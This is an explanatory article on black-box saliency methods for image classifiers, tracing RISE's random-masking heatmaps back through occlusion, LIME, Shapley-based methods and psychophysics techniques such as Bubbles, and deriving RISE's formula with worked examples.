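# Explaining a neural network as a black box: saliency heatmaps and the RISE method

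## What does it mean to explain a neural network as a black box?

Explaining a neural network as a black box means working out what its output depends on without looking inside it or knowing its design. An investigator changes the input, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. For networks that process images, the result is usually a heatmap (also called a saliency map), an image-sized grid of scores for how much each location mattered. One popular method is RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). It hides random parts of an image thousands of times and computes the heatmap from the network's scores for the altered images.

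### From pixels to a heatmap

An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes a picture and returns a score for each class, or kind of thing, that it has learned to recognise. The input consists of three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour picture 224 pixels on a side, a common size, is 150,528 numbers. The output is one number per class, and the standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have a thousand classes. The network computes these scores using its weights, usually millions of numbers that are fixed by training. It also produces intermediate results, called activations, which it computes afresh for each picture, layer by layer.

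Many classifiers end with softmax, a formula that turns the raw score $z_c$ of each class into a probability:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one, so a class can lose probability because another class has gained some, even if its own raw score is unchanged. A fall in a class's probability therefore does not necessarily mean a loss of evidence for that class.

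Each heatmap covers one image and one class. *Explainable AI*, a set of slides by Turek on US military research, shows a satellite image that a network scored as 63% solar farm and 23% shopping mall, with a separate RISE heatmap for each class. Dividing credit for an answer among the parts of an input is called attribution.

Petsiuk and colleagues use such a map to investigate a mistake by ResNet50, a widely used classifier, which reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The heatmap for "cow" was strongest on the one black sheep, so the network had apparently recognised the white sheep and mistaken the black one for a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data. The heatmap prompted this reasonable guess, but it contains no information about the training data, so someone would have to check the guess by counting the black sheep there.

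### Inside or outside

White-box methods compute a heatmap from a network's weights, gradients or activations. A gradient gives, for each input or internal value, the rate at which the class score would change if that value moved slightly. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a standard white-box method, takes the grids of activations from a late layer that still preserves position, weights each grid by its average gradient for the chosen class, and adds the grids together. The positive part of the sum is a coarse heatmap.

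Black-box methods rely only on queries, each of which is one run of the model on one input. This makes them slow. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, while RISE needs thousands of forward passes. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, which adapts RISE to networks that locate objects, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this and recommend white-box methods for large-scale or real-time work. They also claim two advantages for black-box methods. These methods save developers time because they need little adjustment from one model to the next, and they are arguably more intuitive because they directly measure how the output changes when part of the input is removed. White-box methods often rely instead on a rule of thumb for passing importance back through the layers. The claim about directness seems right, though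 black-box methods measure the network's response to a damaged picture.

### Model induction, DARPA's name for the wider family

Experimenting on a model from outside can produce heatmaps and other kinds of explanation. The name for this family of methods, "model induction", comes from DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military. In August 2016 DARPA invited bids for a programme on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), intended to help people who depend on AI systems understand them, trust them to the right degree and manage them. Work began in May 2017. By 2019, when Gunning and Aha described the programme in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, eleven teams were building explainable systems and a twelfth was studying the psychology of explanation.

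DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), starts from the premise that the most accurate learning methods, especially deep networks, are often the hardest to explain, while methods that are easy to explain, such as decision trees, are less accurate. It gives three examples of strategies for easing this trade-off.

Deep explanation keeps deep learning but changes the network, or the way it learns, so that its internal features are easier to explain. One suggestion was to train a second network to put the first one's decisions into words. The interpretable models strategy replaces the opaque network with something whose structure a person can follow, such as a compact list of rules or a model of causes and effects. In model induction, researchers leave the original model unchanged and experiment on it as a black box to "infer an approximate, explainable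 model". Of the three, only model induction works on a model whose owner won't retrain it or reveal its internals. DARPA said it funded such work because the techniques could apply to almost any use of machine learning.

The call's example of model induction was LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced this method, which fits a simple model to a classifier's responses near one input. DARPA also allowed techniques that use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations, so the label covered both approximations of a model and plausible stories about it. In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an interview from the programme's first phase, programme manager David Gunning acknowledged that an induced model might not be the exact algorithm at work in the black box.

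The three strategies remained at the end of the programme, with little change of wording. In their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write that deep explanation produces explanations as well as predictions, interpretable models are easier for machine-learning experts to inspect, and model induction makes approximate explainable models from opaque ones. They list saliency maps among the techniques the teams explored. They conclude that no universal solution exists yet, because different users need different explanations.

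DARPA's programme partly funded RISE, as Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge, and the agency's slides later presented it as one of the programme's results. But RISE co-author Saenko belonged to a team led from Berkeley, which Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed under deep learning rather than "model induction". Gunning gave the "model induction" label to a team at Rutgers that explains a classifier by picking out instructive training examples. DARPA's labels classified teams, so they are a poor guide to the individual methods those teams produced.

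RISE does only the first half of model induction as the call defines it. It experiments on the model as a black box, but it produces a heatmap, which provides much less than an approximate, explainable model. Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as a model simple enough to show to a person. Such a model takes a list of which patches of the picture are present and returns a predicted score, so anyone can try it on a new combination of patches and check the prediction against the real classifier. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, similarly define an explanation as a rule that predicts how the black box will respond, and its faithfulness as the accuracy of those predictions.

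The "cow" heatmap makes no such predictions. It is a grid of numbers about one photograph, so nobody can use it to work out what score the network would give if the grass were removed and the black sheep stayed, or what the network would do with the next photograph of a black sheep. A heatmap also can't show a reason that has no location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of present and absent patches could explain. A heatmap couldn't explain it either. In practice, LIME and RISE differ less than their definitions suggest, because LIME's explanations of images usually reach the user as highlighted patches too. But LIME has a fitted model behind the patches, which a sceptic can test.

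### Attention, and the senses of "black box"

People often describe a heatmap as a picture of what the network "pays attention to". This phrase is mainly confusing for transformers, a type of network whose layers compute numbers called attention weights, which set how much each part of the input draws on every other part. Attention weights are internal activations, so reading them requires white-box access, and many image classifiers, such as ResNet50, don't have them. A heatmap made by hiding parts of the picture doesn't use attention weights, so the procedure is the same whether or not the network has them.

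The AFCEA interview is a good example of this confusion. It mentions an "attention mechanism" when describing a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This appears to be a demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 hand-picked photographs and used LIME to show people what was wrong with it. Their classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used features from an early layer of the Inception network and no attention weights.

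In ordinary use, "black box" means any model too complicated to follow, so a network can be a black box even if all its weights are public. Researchers on explanation use the term for a kind of access, but they disagree about how much access it allows. Someone with only query access could not run Fong and Vedaldi's method, even though their title includes "Black Boxes" and they define a black box as a map from inputs to outputs. The method uses gradient descent to search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score, repeatedly computing the gradient and adjusting the mask that hides the region (300 times in their usual settings).

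In a footnote to their paper on D-RISE, the version of RISE for object detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues define a black-box method as one with no access to the model's internal parameters. Two earlier methods, including Fong and Vedaldi's, are black-box only by their creators' looser definition. They work on any differentiable image classifier, but they need its weights and gradients. RISE and LIME meet the stricter definition, as does an older method that slides a blank square across the picture.

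One team's work in DARPA's programme was also a borderline case. Gunning describes it as "causal model induction" that treats the learned model as a "grey box", and Gunning and Aha report that the team's system probed the model's internal representations. Prospective users usually need to know whether a method will run on a model that returns only scores. That depends on whether the method meets the strict definition, and it can't be inferred from "black box" in a title or "model induction" in a programme plan.

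### Who has to work from outside

A firm that rents access to a classifier through an online service can send it pictures and receive scores, but it cannot compute gradients because it does not have the weights. Petsiuk and colleagues name proprietary models and online interfaces as cases where white-box methods cannot be used. Some testers and regulators may also lack the weights, although a regulator with enough authority could demand them. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, lists both groups among the people who need explanations, along with developers and end users.

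Some people who have a network's weights still have reason to treat it as a black box. If a tester is choosing between two classifiers with different architectures and uses a different white-box method for each, any difference between the heatmaps could come from either the methods or the classifiers. Some white-box methods also need new code for each new type of layer. A black-box method uses the same queries for both classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations are especially useful when one method can produce them for any model, because practitioners can then compare a variety of models. They add that such a method can also explain classifiers that haven't been invented yet.

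RISE works regardless of what is inside the model, but it needs an output that it can treat as a single score. An object detector returns many boxes, each with a position and a class. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detection, describes RISE as applicable to any vision-based model, which can overstate its generality. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), which evaluates four black-box methods with industrial uses in mind, notes that RISE and LIME can be adapted to detectors but mainly explain the classification and cannot account for where the detector placed the box.

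## How was a network probed from outside before RISE?

Vision scientists were hiding random parts of pictures well before anyone did so to explain a neural network. They faced much the same problem, because nobody can read the strengths of the connections in a person's brain. To find out which part of a face people use to identify it, an experimenter has to alter the picture and record their answers. From 2014 onwards, machine learning researchers developed several ways of doing this to networks, at first covering one patch at a time and later hiding many at once.

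### Bubbles and reverse correlation

Reverse correlation is the older of two techniques from the study of human perception. On every trial, the experimenter adds random noise to one of two signals, and the observer reports which signal was there. The experimenter then averages the noise separately for each answer and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, called a classification image, shows where the noise influenced the observer's answers. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* traces the method to Ahumada, who developed it with colleagues to study hearing, although most later users have studied vision.

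Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, hid most of the picture instead of adding noise to it. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) describe the procedure in full in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*. Forty-five students in Glasgow learned ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group then named the face, another judged its sex and another said whether it was expressive. The students saw each face through a grey mask with soft-edged round holes, called "bubbles", at random positions. The experimenters split the picture into six layers, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and cut separate holes for each layer except the coarsest, which stayed visible as a background. They adjusted the number of holes so that students answered correctly 75% of the time. Students needed an average of 33 bubbles to name a face, 20 to judge its sex and 15 to judge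 its expression.

The resulting map is a ratio. If $W_t(u)$ is how visible location $u$ was on trial $t$, the map's value there is

$$B(u) = \frac{\sum_{t\ \text{correct}} W_t(u)}{\sum_{\text{all } t} W_t(u)}$$

A location that made no difference scores about 0.75, the overall rate of correct answers, and a higher score means seeing it helped. In the finest layer, people used the eyes, mouth and chin to name a face, one eye to judge its sex and the mouth to judge its expression. Bonnar and colleagues also ran the procedure on a simple computer program that compared each masked face with stored ones. The program's maps only partly matched the human ones, so people were not simply using whichever regions varied most between the pictures.

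RISE does a very similar calculation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits many explanation methods into one framework, describes a pixel's RISE score as the model's average prediction when that pixel is visible, ignoring the masks' soft edges. The Bubbles ratio is the share of correct answers when a location is visible. If RISE replaced the class score with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two calculations would be nearly identical. Bonnar and colleagues pooled trials over twenty pictures to describe a task, whereas RISE describes a single picture. The resemblance is not evidence that RISE was based on Bubbles, since anyone who hides things at random and averages the results will arrive at something like this ratio.

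### Two objections to Bubbles, and its use on machines

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, argue that reverse correlation is generally better than Bubbles, partly on mathematical grounds. They consider an observer who multiplies the picture by an internal template, location by location, sums the results with some random error and compares the total with a threshold. For this observer, reverse correlation produces a classification image that recovers the whole template, up to a constant factor. A Bubbles map recovers the template only where the two signals being distinguished differ, and blurs the result twice by the shape of the bubble. The proof covers only linear observers, and deep networks are not linear.

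Murray and Gold's other objection is that fragments can change how people do the task. Suppose any one of five features is enough to identify a face, and people normally look at one. When they see only fragments, they have to use whichever feature appears, so the map will mark all five. Murray and Gold tested this with Kanizsa squares, in which four clipped circles create the illusion of a square. In earlier work with reverse correlation, people judging whether the square was fat or thin had used one or two whole vertical sides, including the illusory edges between the circles. Murray and Gold report that bubbles drastically changed people's strategies. This seems the more serious objection for anyone explaining a network, because a network may also use evidence in fragments that it would hardly need if it saw the whole picture.

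Both techniques transfer easily to machines. In 2018, the year RISE was published, Xu, Garrod and colleagues applied Bubbles to a ten-layer network that they had trained to recognise 2,000 computer-generated faces (*Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*). They ran 12,000 trials at each of ten densities, from 200 to 2,000 bubbles, and measured how much a pixel's visibility revealed about whether the network would be right. At one fairly fine level of detail, the important pixels were on the eyebrows and nose. A white-box heatmap marked similar regions of the face but could not separate fine detail from coarse. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* used bubbles on classifiers built from a network's activations, with settings copied from an experiment on rats, so that animals and machines were tested with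 the same procedure.

Machines can also be tested over a very large number of trials. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) used about ten million trials to compute classification images for telling digits apart. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* applied reverse correlation to speech classifiers, using between 9,800 and 20,000 noisy inputs for each.

Bubbles requires many trials, which is an obstacle when the subjects are people. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, collected roughly 36,000 human trials to make Bubbles maps for 40 images, or 900 per image, and concluded that the technique is impractical for large studies. They add that it assumes people weight features the same way from one repetition to the next, and that it may miss features that matter only in combination. They still found the maps informative, because pictures reduced to the regions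 Bubbles picked out reproduced people's image-by-image pattern of successes and errors better than pictures of the object with its background removed (a consistency of 0.56 against 0.38). The number of trials is hardly an obstacle with a network, for which 900 queries is modest.

### Sliding a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know in 2014 whether an image classifier recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the network, moved the square and ran it again until they had covered the whole picture. For each position $u$ of the square they recorded $f_c(x^{(u)})$, the probability of the correct class $c$ for the covered picture $x^{(u)}$. The important places on their map are therefore the low ones. Later users often plot the drop instead:

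$$S_c(u) = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(u)})$$

They made a second map showing the most probable class for each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car where the correct label was the wheel, the probability of that label fell most when the square covered the wheel. In a picture of people with an Afghan hound, the probability of the correct label fell when the square covered the dog rather than the people.

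Zeiler and Fergus had access to the network's internals, so they could compare these maps with the activity of the strongest feature in its fifth layer. That feature responded to lettering on the bodywork in the car picture and to faces in the hound picture, but in both cases the classification depended more on something else. A feature can be strongly active and still have little effect on the classification, which is a good reason to measure the output directly.

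They concluded that the network used more than the broad scene. The maps support this for the three photographs shown, but three examples are weak evidence about a network with a thousand classes. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, a teaching text, recalls that the result was surprising at the time because it was far from clear that a dog classifier would depend on any small part of an image. Bau also lists the drawbacks: the grey square is an arbitrary choice of what to hide and how, the scan takes hundreds of runs, and the map describes a single image.

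Another drawback is that the square hides only one place at a time. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a small square would leave plenty of snow visible, so the probability might barely change wherever the square was placed, and the map could fail to show that the classifier relied on the snow. A larger square would hide more of the snow but blur the map. Fong and Vedaldi note more generally that occluding fixed regions does not account for the joint effect of removing several of them.

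Ribeiro and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested a method that removes one feature at a time. It did badly on decision trees, which classify by a chain of yes-or-no questions, because removing a single feature often had no effect on the answer.

### LIME fits a simple model

LIME hides several parts of the picture at once and then uses regression to estimate how much each part contributed to the classifier's score. Ribeiro and colleagues first divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. A list $z'$ has a one for each visible superpixel and a zero for each hidden one. To make a sample, LIME picks at random how many superpixels to keep and then which ones, turns the rest grey, and runs the classifier on the resulting image $z$. After a few thousand samples, it has a table that pairs each list with its score.

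It then looks for a simple model $g$, the surrogate, that predicts the scores from the lists. In its general form, the explanation for image $x$ is

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g}\ \bigl[\,L_x(g) + \Omega(g)\,\bigr]$$

Here $L_x(g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For images, $g$ is linear, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, so each superpixel has one weight, and the error is

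$$L_x(g) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The proximity weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the sample and the original grows, so an image with most of its patches greyed out has little effect on the fit. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight shrinks. The penalty $\Omega$ rules out any model with more than $K$ non-zero weights. Finding the best such model exactly is intractable, so LIME first chooses $K$ superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

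The output is a short list of patches with weights, positive for patches that raise the class score and negative for those that lower it. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the Inception network's top scores for a photograph containing an acoustic guitar: 32% electric guitar, 24% acoustic guitar and 21% Labrador. With $K$ set to 10, the patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which made the mistake look understandable.

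In 2016, explaining one image this way took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the image, no linear model will approximate it well. A user can detect this by checking how well the linear model predicts the classifier's scores on the samples.

Fong and Vedaldi object that LIME's heatmap can be no finer than its superpixels, which LIME fixes before running the classifier. The choice of proximity weights is another difficulty. Ribeiro and colleagues picked a reasonable-looking formula but don't justify choosing it over others, and a different width $\sigma$ can give a different explanation.

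### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Game theory has a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to explanation methods, including LIME, by treating the parts of the input as players and the model's output as the payoff. Let $F$ be the set of superpixels and $f(S)$ the class score when only those in $S$ are visible. The share of superpixel $i$ is

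$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in score when $i$ is added to the patches in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the patches in $S$ are uncovered before $i$ in a random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in score from uncovering $i$, over all possible orders.

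The Shapley calculation divides credit between pieces of evidence that duplicate each other. Suppose a picture contains two patches of snow, and the classifier's score for "wolf" is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 when only one is, and 0.1 when neither is. Covering one patch at a time lowers the score by only 0.1, so occlusion gives each patch a credit of 0.1, even though covering both lowers the score by 0.8. In the Shapley calculation, a patch adds 0.7 if it is revealed first and 0.1 if it is revealed second, so each gets the average, 0.4, and the two credits add up to 0.8.

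The same example shows what LIME's proximity weights do. If $\sigma$ is very large, all four versions of the picture get equal weight, and a linear fit with a constant term gives each patch 0.4. If $\sigma$ is very small, the version with both patches hidden gets almost no weight, and the fit gives each patch about 0.1, as occlusion does. LIME's result can fall anywhere between these values depending on $\sigma$, which the user may never have checked.

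Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each feature one number and sum them, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the numbers plus a base value equal the model's output. Missingness means that features absent from the original input get zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number does not fall. LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues set it up violates local accuracy, consistency, or both.

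The theorem applies only after someone has decided how to represent a missing feature. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so Lundberg and Lee average over the values that the missing features might have taken. If the features are assumed to be independent and the model linear, this amounts to filling in an average value, much as LIME fills in grey. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, say that how to fill in missing features is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method. The uniqueness result is therefore weaker than it sounds, because two people who fill them in differently can both compute correct Shapley values and get different heatmaps.

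The exact sum is also too long to compute. A picture with 50 superpixels has $2^{50}$ possible subsets, about a thousand trillion, and each needs a query. Shapley sampling replaces the sum with a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples. For superpixel $i$, it puts the superpixels in a random order, uncovers those that come before $i$, and queries the model twice, with $i$ hidden and with $i$ visible. The difference between the two outputs is one sample of $\phi_i$. The average of many samples approaches the true value, and the error halves each time the number of samples quadruples. The method is wasteful because it repeats this separately for each superpixel.

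KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the shares at once. It is LIME's regression with a different weighting and no penalty for complexity. With $M$ superpixels, of which $|z'|$ are visible, the weight of a sample is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

With this formula, the weights of the best linear fit are exactly the Shapley values, provided the regression includes every subset. In practice, the regression uses a random sample of them. The formula gives infinite weight to the complete picture and to the completely hidden one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier at both. Among the other samples, those with almost everything visible or almost everything hidden get the most weight. For ten superpixels, a sample with one visible patch counts 70 times as much as one with five. LIME's formula, by contrast, gives a nearly empty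 picture the least weight.

Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than Shapley sampling for similar accuracy. But both methods suit a few dozen features far better than 50,000 pixels, and Bau makes the same point about SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP. For images, the user therefore still needs superpixels.

### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi avoided superpixels by searching for one good mask instead of averaging over many random ones. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a value from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept), and $\Phi(x; m)$ is the picture after deletion, for which they usually used a heavy blur. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to destroy the class score while deleting as little as possible:

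$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

The first term is the total amount deleted and the second is the remaining score. The number $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. In the reverse version, the preservation game, the aim is to keep as little of the picture as possible while maintaining the score. The two games can have different answers. If a photograph shows two dogs, keeping one may be enough to maintain the "dog" score, but the deletion game requires removing both.

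Because the search can change all the pixels together, it can find combinations that a sliding square would miss. It can also find masks that fool the network without removing the object. Early attempts produced masks that drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, or sharp artificial marks in the sky beside a pole. Fong and Vedaldi made such masks harder to find by optimising a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarging it smoothly, penalising abrupt changes within it, and shifting the picture slightly at random during the search.

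The researchers used the cleaned-up masks to make claims that they could check by editing the picture. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask fell on a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. In a picture of a truck, a competing white-box method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850.

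The remaining awkwardness was $\lambda$. If it is too high, the search deletes too little to affect the score, and if it is too low, it deletes more than it needs to. Vedaldi, Fong and Patrick (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, published the year after RISE, removed it by fixing the area in advance. For each area $a$ they look for the smooth mask that keeps that much of the picture and gives the highest score, and then take the smallest area that is good enough:

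$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m) = a}{\operatorname{argmax}} f_c(\Phi(x; m)), \qquad a^* = \min\{a : f_c(\Phi(x; m_a)) \geq \Phi_0\}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks and $\Phi_0$ is the score that counts as good enough. Vedaldi and colleagues call the mask $m_{a^*}$ extremal because no mask in $\mathcal{M}$ that keeps a smaller part of the picture would reach $\Phi_0$. The only setting to choose in their optimisation is $\Phi_0$.

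Both searches follow gradients, so they are not strictly black-box methods. Someone limited to queries could in principle estimate the gradient by slightly changing each value of the mask in turn. For a 28 × 28 mask, each step would take 785 queries, one for the current mask and one for each of its 784 values. Fong and Vedaldi usually run 300 steps, so one heatmap would take about 235,000 queries, compared with the thousands that RISE needs.

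## How does RISE turn random masks into a heatmap?

RISE draws thousands of masks at random instead of searching for a good one. It runs the network once on each masked picture, then adds the masks together, weighting each by the class score its picture received. Places that tend to be visible when the score is high build up large totals, and the heatmap is these totals after some rescaling.

### The definition of importance

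Petsiuk and colleagues begin by defining what the heatmap should measure. Let $I$ be the image and $f$ the model, which returns a single number such as the probability of "sheep". A mask $M$ gives each pixel a 1 (visible) or a 0 (hidden), and $I \odot M$ is the picture after multiplying each pixel's three colour values by its mask value. Because the mask is random, the score $f(I \odot M)$ is random too. The importance of pixel $u$ is the expected score over all the masks that leave $u$ visible:

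$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I \odot M) \mid M(u) = 1\,]$$

"Expected" here means the average over every such mask, weighted by the mask's probability. If the model relies on the part of the picture that contains $u$, masks that show $u$ will get high scores on average. The other visible parts vary at random from mask to mask, so the average covers many combinations of them.

This helps when the same evidence appears twice. In the earlier example, the "wolf" score depended on two patches of snow, and covering one at a time made little difference. If each patch is visible half the time, each gets an importance of 0.85, the average of the scores with both visible (0.9) and with only that patch visible (0.8). A part of the picture that doesn't affect the score gets 0.65, the average of all four cases (0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1), so the snow stands out.

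### From the definition to a weighted sum

The definition involves a condition, that $u$ is visible, which seems to require a separate calculation for each pixel. A few lines of algebra remove it. The expectation is a sum over every possible mask $m$:

$$S(u) = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, P[M = m \mid M(u) = 1]$$

A conditional probability is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition, so

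$$S(u) = \frac{1}{P[M(u) = 1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, P[M = m,\ M(u) = 1]$$

The probability inside the sum is now the chance that the random mask is $m$ and also shows $u$. If $m$ hides $u$, this is impossible and the probability is 0. If $m$ shows $u$, the extra requirement changes nothing and the probability is just $P[M = m]$. Since $m(u)$ is itself 0 when $m$ hides $u$ and 1 when $m$ shows it, a single product covers both cases:

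$$P[M = m,\ M(u) = 1] = m(u)\, P[M = m]$$

The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1, so $P[M(u) = 1] = \mathbb{E}[M(u)]$. Putting these together gives

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(u)]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(u)\, P[M = m]$$

The score $f(I \odot m)$ does not depend on the pixel $u$, so each run of the model on a masked picture contributes to every pixel's importance. The whole heatmap is therefore a weighted sum of masks.

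There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws $N$ of them, $M_1, \ldots, M_N$, and uses a Monte Carlo estimate:

$$S(u) \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(u)\, f(I \odot M_i)}{N\, \mathbb{E}[M(u)]}$$

The factor $P[M = m]$ no longer appears because more likely masks already occur more often in the sample. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[M(u)]$ corrects for how often each pixel is visible, as *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods, describes it. When every pixel has the same chance $p$ of being visible, $\mathbb{E}[M(u)]$ is $p$.

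Some versions, including the formula in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), leave out this division. This doesn't change the order of pixels within a single heatmap, because the division scales every pixel by the same number. It does matter when comparing values between two maps made with different $p$.

The formula divides by a pixel's expected visibility, whereas the Bubbles ratio divides by its actual visibility over the trials. A pixel that happens to be visible slightly more often than average therefore gets a slightly higher RISE score, regardless of its importance to the network.

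### A four-pixel example

Suppose a picture has four pixels, $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row. Only $a$ affects the model's output, which is 0.9 when $a$ is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden. With $p = 0.5$ and four masks, RISE divides each pixel's total by $0.5 \times 4 = 2$.

| Visible pixels | Model's score | Added to $a$ | Added to $b$ | Added to $c$ | Added to $d$ |
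|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| $c, d$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $a, c$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $b, d$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total divided by 2 | | **0.9** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.1** |

RISE correctly picked out $a$, but it gave $d$ a much lower score than $b$ and $c$, although the model ignores all three. Someone reading this map might conclude that $d$ counts against the class.

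The full set of 16 masks shows that it doesn't. Pixel $a$ is visible in eight of them, and the model returns 0.9 every time, so its importance is 0.9. Pixel $d$ is also visible in eight, four with $a$ and four without, so its importance is $(4 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1)/8 = 0.5$. Pixels $b$ and $c$ also have an importance of 0.5. The low score for $d$ was sampling error, because neither of the masks that showed $d$ also showed $a$. Adding two masks, $\{a, d\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, would bring $b$, $c$ and $d$ level at about 0.37, still below the true 0.5.

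An irrelevant pixel scores 0.5 here rather than zero, so the numbers in a RISE map mean something only in comparison with one another.

### Making the masks

Four pixels can be hidden one by one, but for photographs Petsiuk and colleagues draw a small grid and enlarge it. For a picture 224 pixels on a side, their settings work as follows:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability $p = 0.5$, and otherwise to 0.
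2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new value a blend of the nearest grid values.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random position, up to 32 pixels down and 32 across.

Dividing 224 by 7 gives 32, and enlarging the mask to eight times 32, or 256 pixels, leaves 32 spare pixels in which to move the window. The seven cells stretch across all 256 pixels, so each is nearly 37 pixels wide. The resulting picture has soft-edged blotches, with many pixels dimmed rather than fully shown or hidden.

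RISE places the window randomly, in the paper's words, "to allow more flexible masking". Without this, every mask would be an enlarged 7 × 7 grid in the same position. The weighted sum of the masks would be such a grid too, so the heatmap would contain only 49 independent numbers. Moving the window shifts the cell boundaries from mask to mask, which lets the heatmap vary between the fixed grid positions, although it stays blurry.

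Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for using coarse masks. One is that hiding pixels independently may act like an adversarial change, where slightly altering the pixels changes the score a lot. They offer no experiment to support this. The masks that fooled the network in Fong and Vedaldi's early attempts came from a deliberate search for whatever would lower the score, and random speckle is less likely to produce such a pattern. But speckle does fill the picture with sharp edges that ordinary photographs don't have, and smooth masks avoid this.

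The other reason for using a grid is that it reduces the number of possible masks. A 224 × 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, which allow $2^{50176}$ different masks, a number with 15,105 digits. The grid's 49 cells allow $2^{49}$ patterns, about 563 trillion. Petsiuk and colleagues say that a larger space of masks needs more samples for a good estimate.

This seems right in practice, but the number of possible masks can't be the whole explanation, because 8,000 is also a negligible share of 563 trillion. The accuracy of a random average depends on how much the samples vary, not directly on how many possibilities there are. If each pixel were masked independently, all the masks would do nearly the same thing. In any patch of 32 × 32 pixels, almost every mask would leave between 45% and 55% of the 1,024 pixels visible. No mask would hide a whole sheep's head, so we would learn very little from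 the scores about whether the head mattered. With 49 cells, a random mask often hides or reveals an entire feature.

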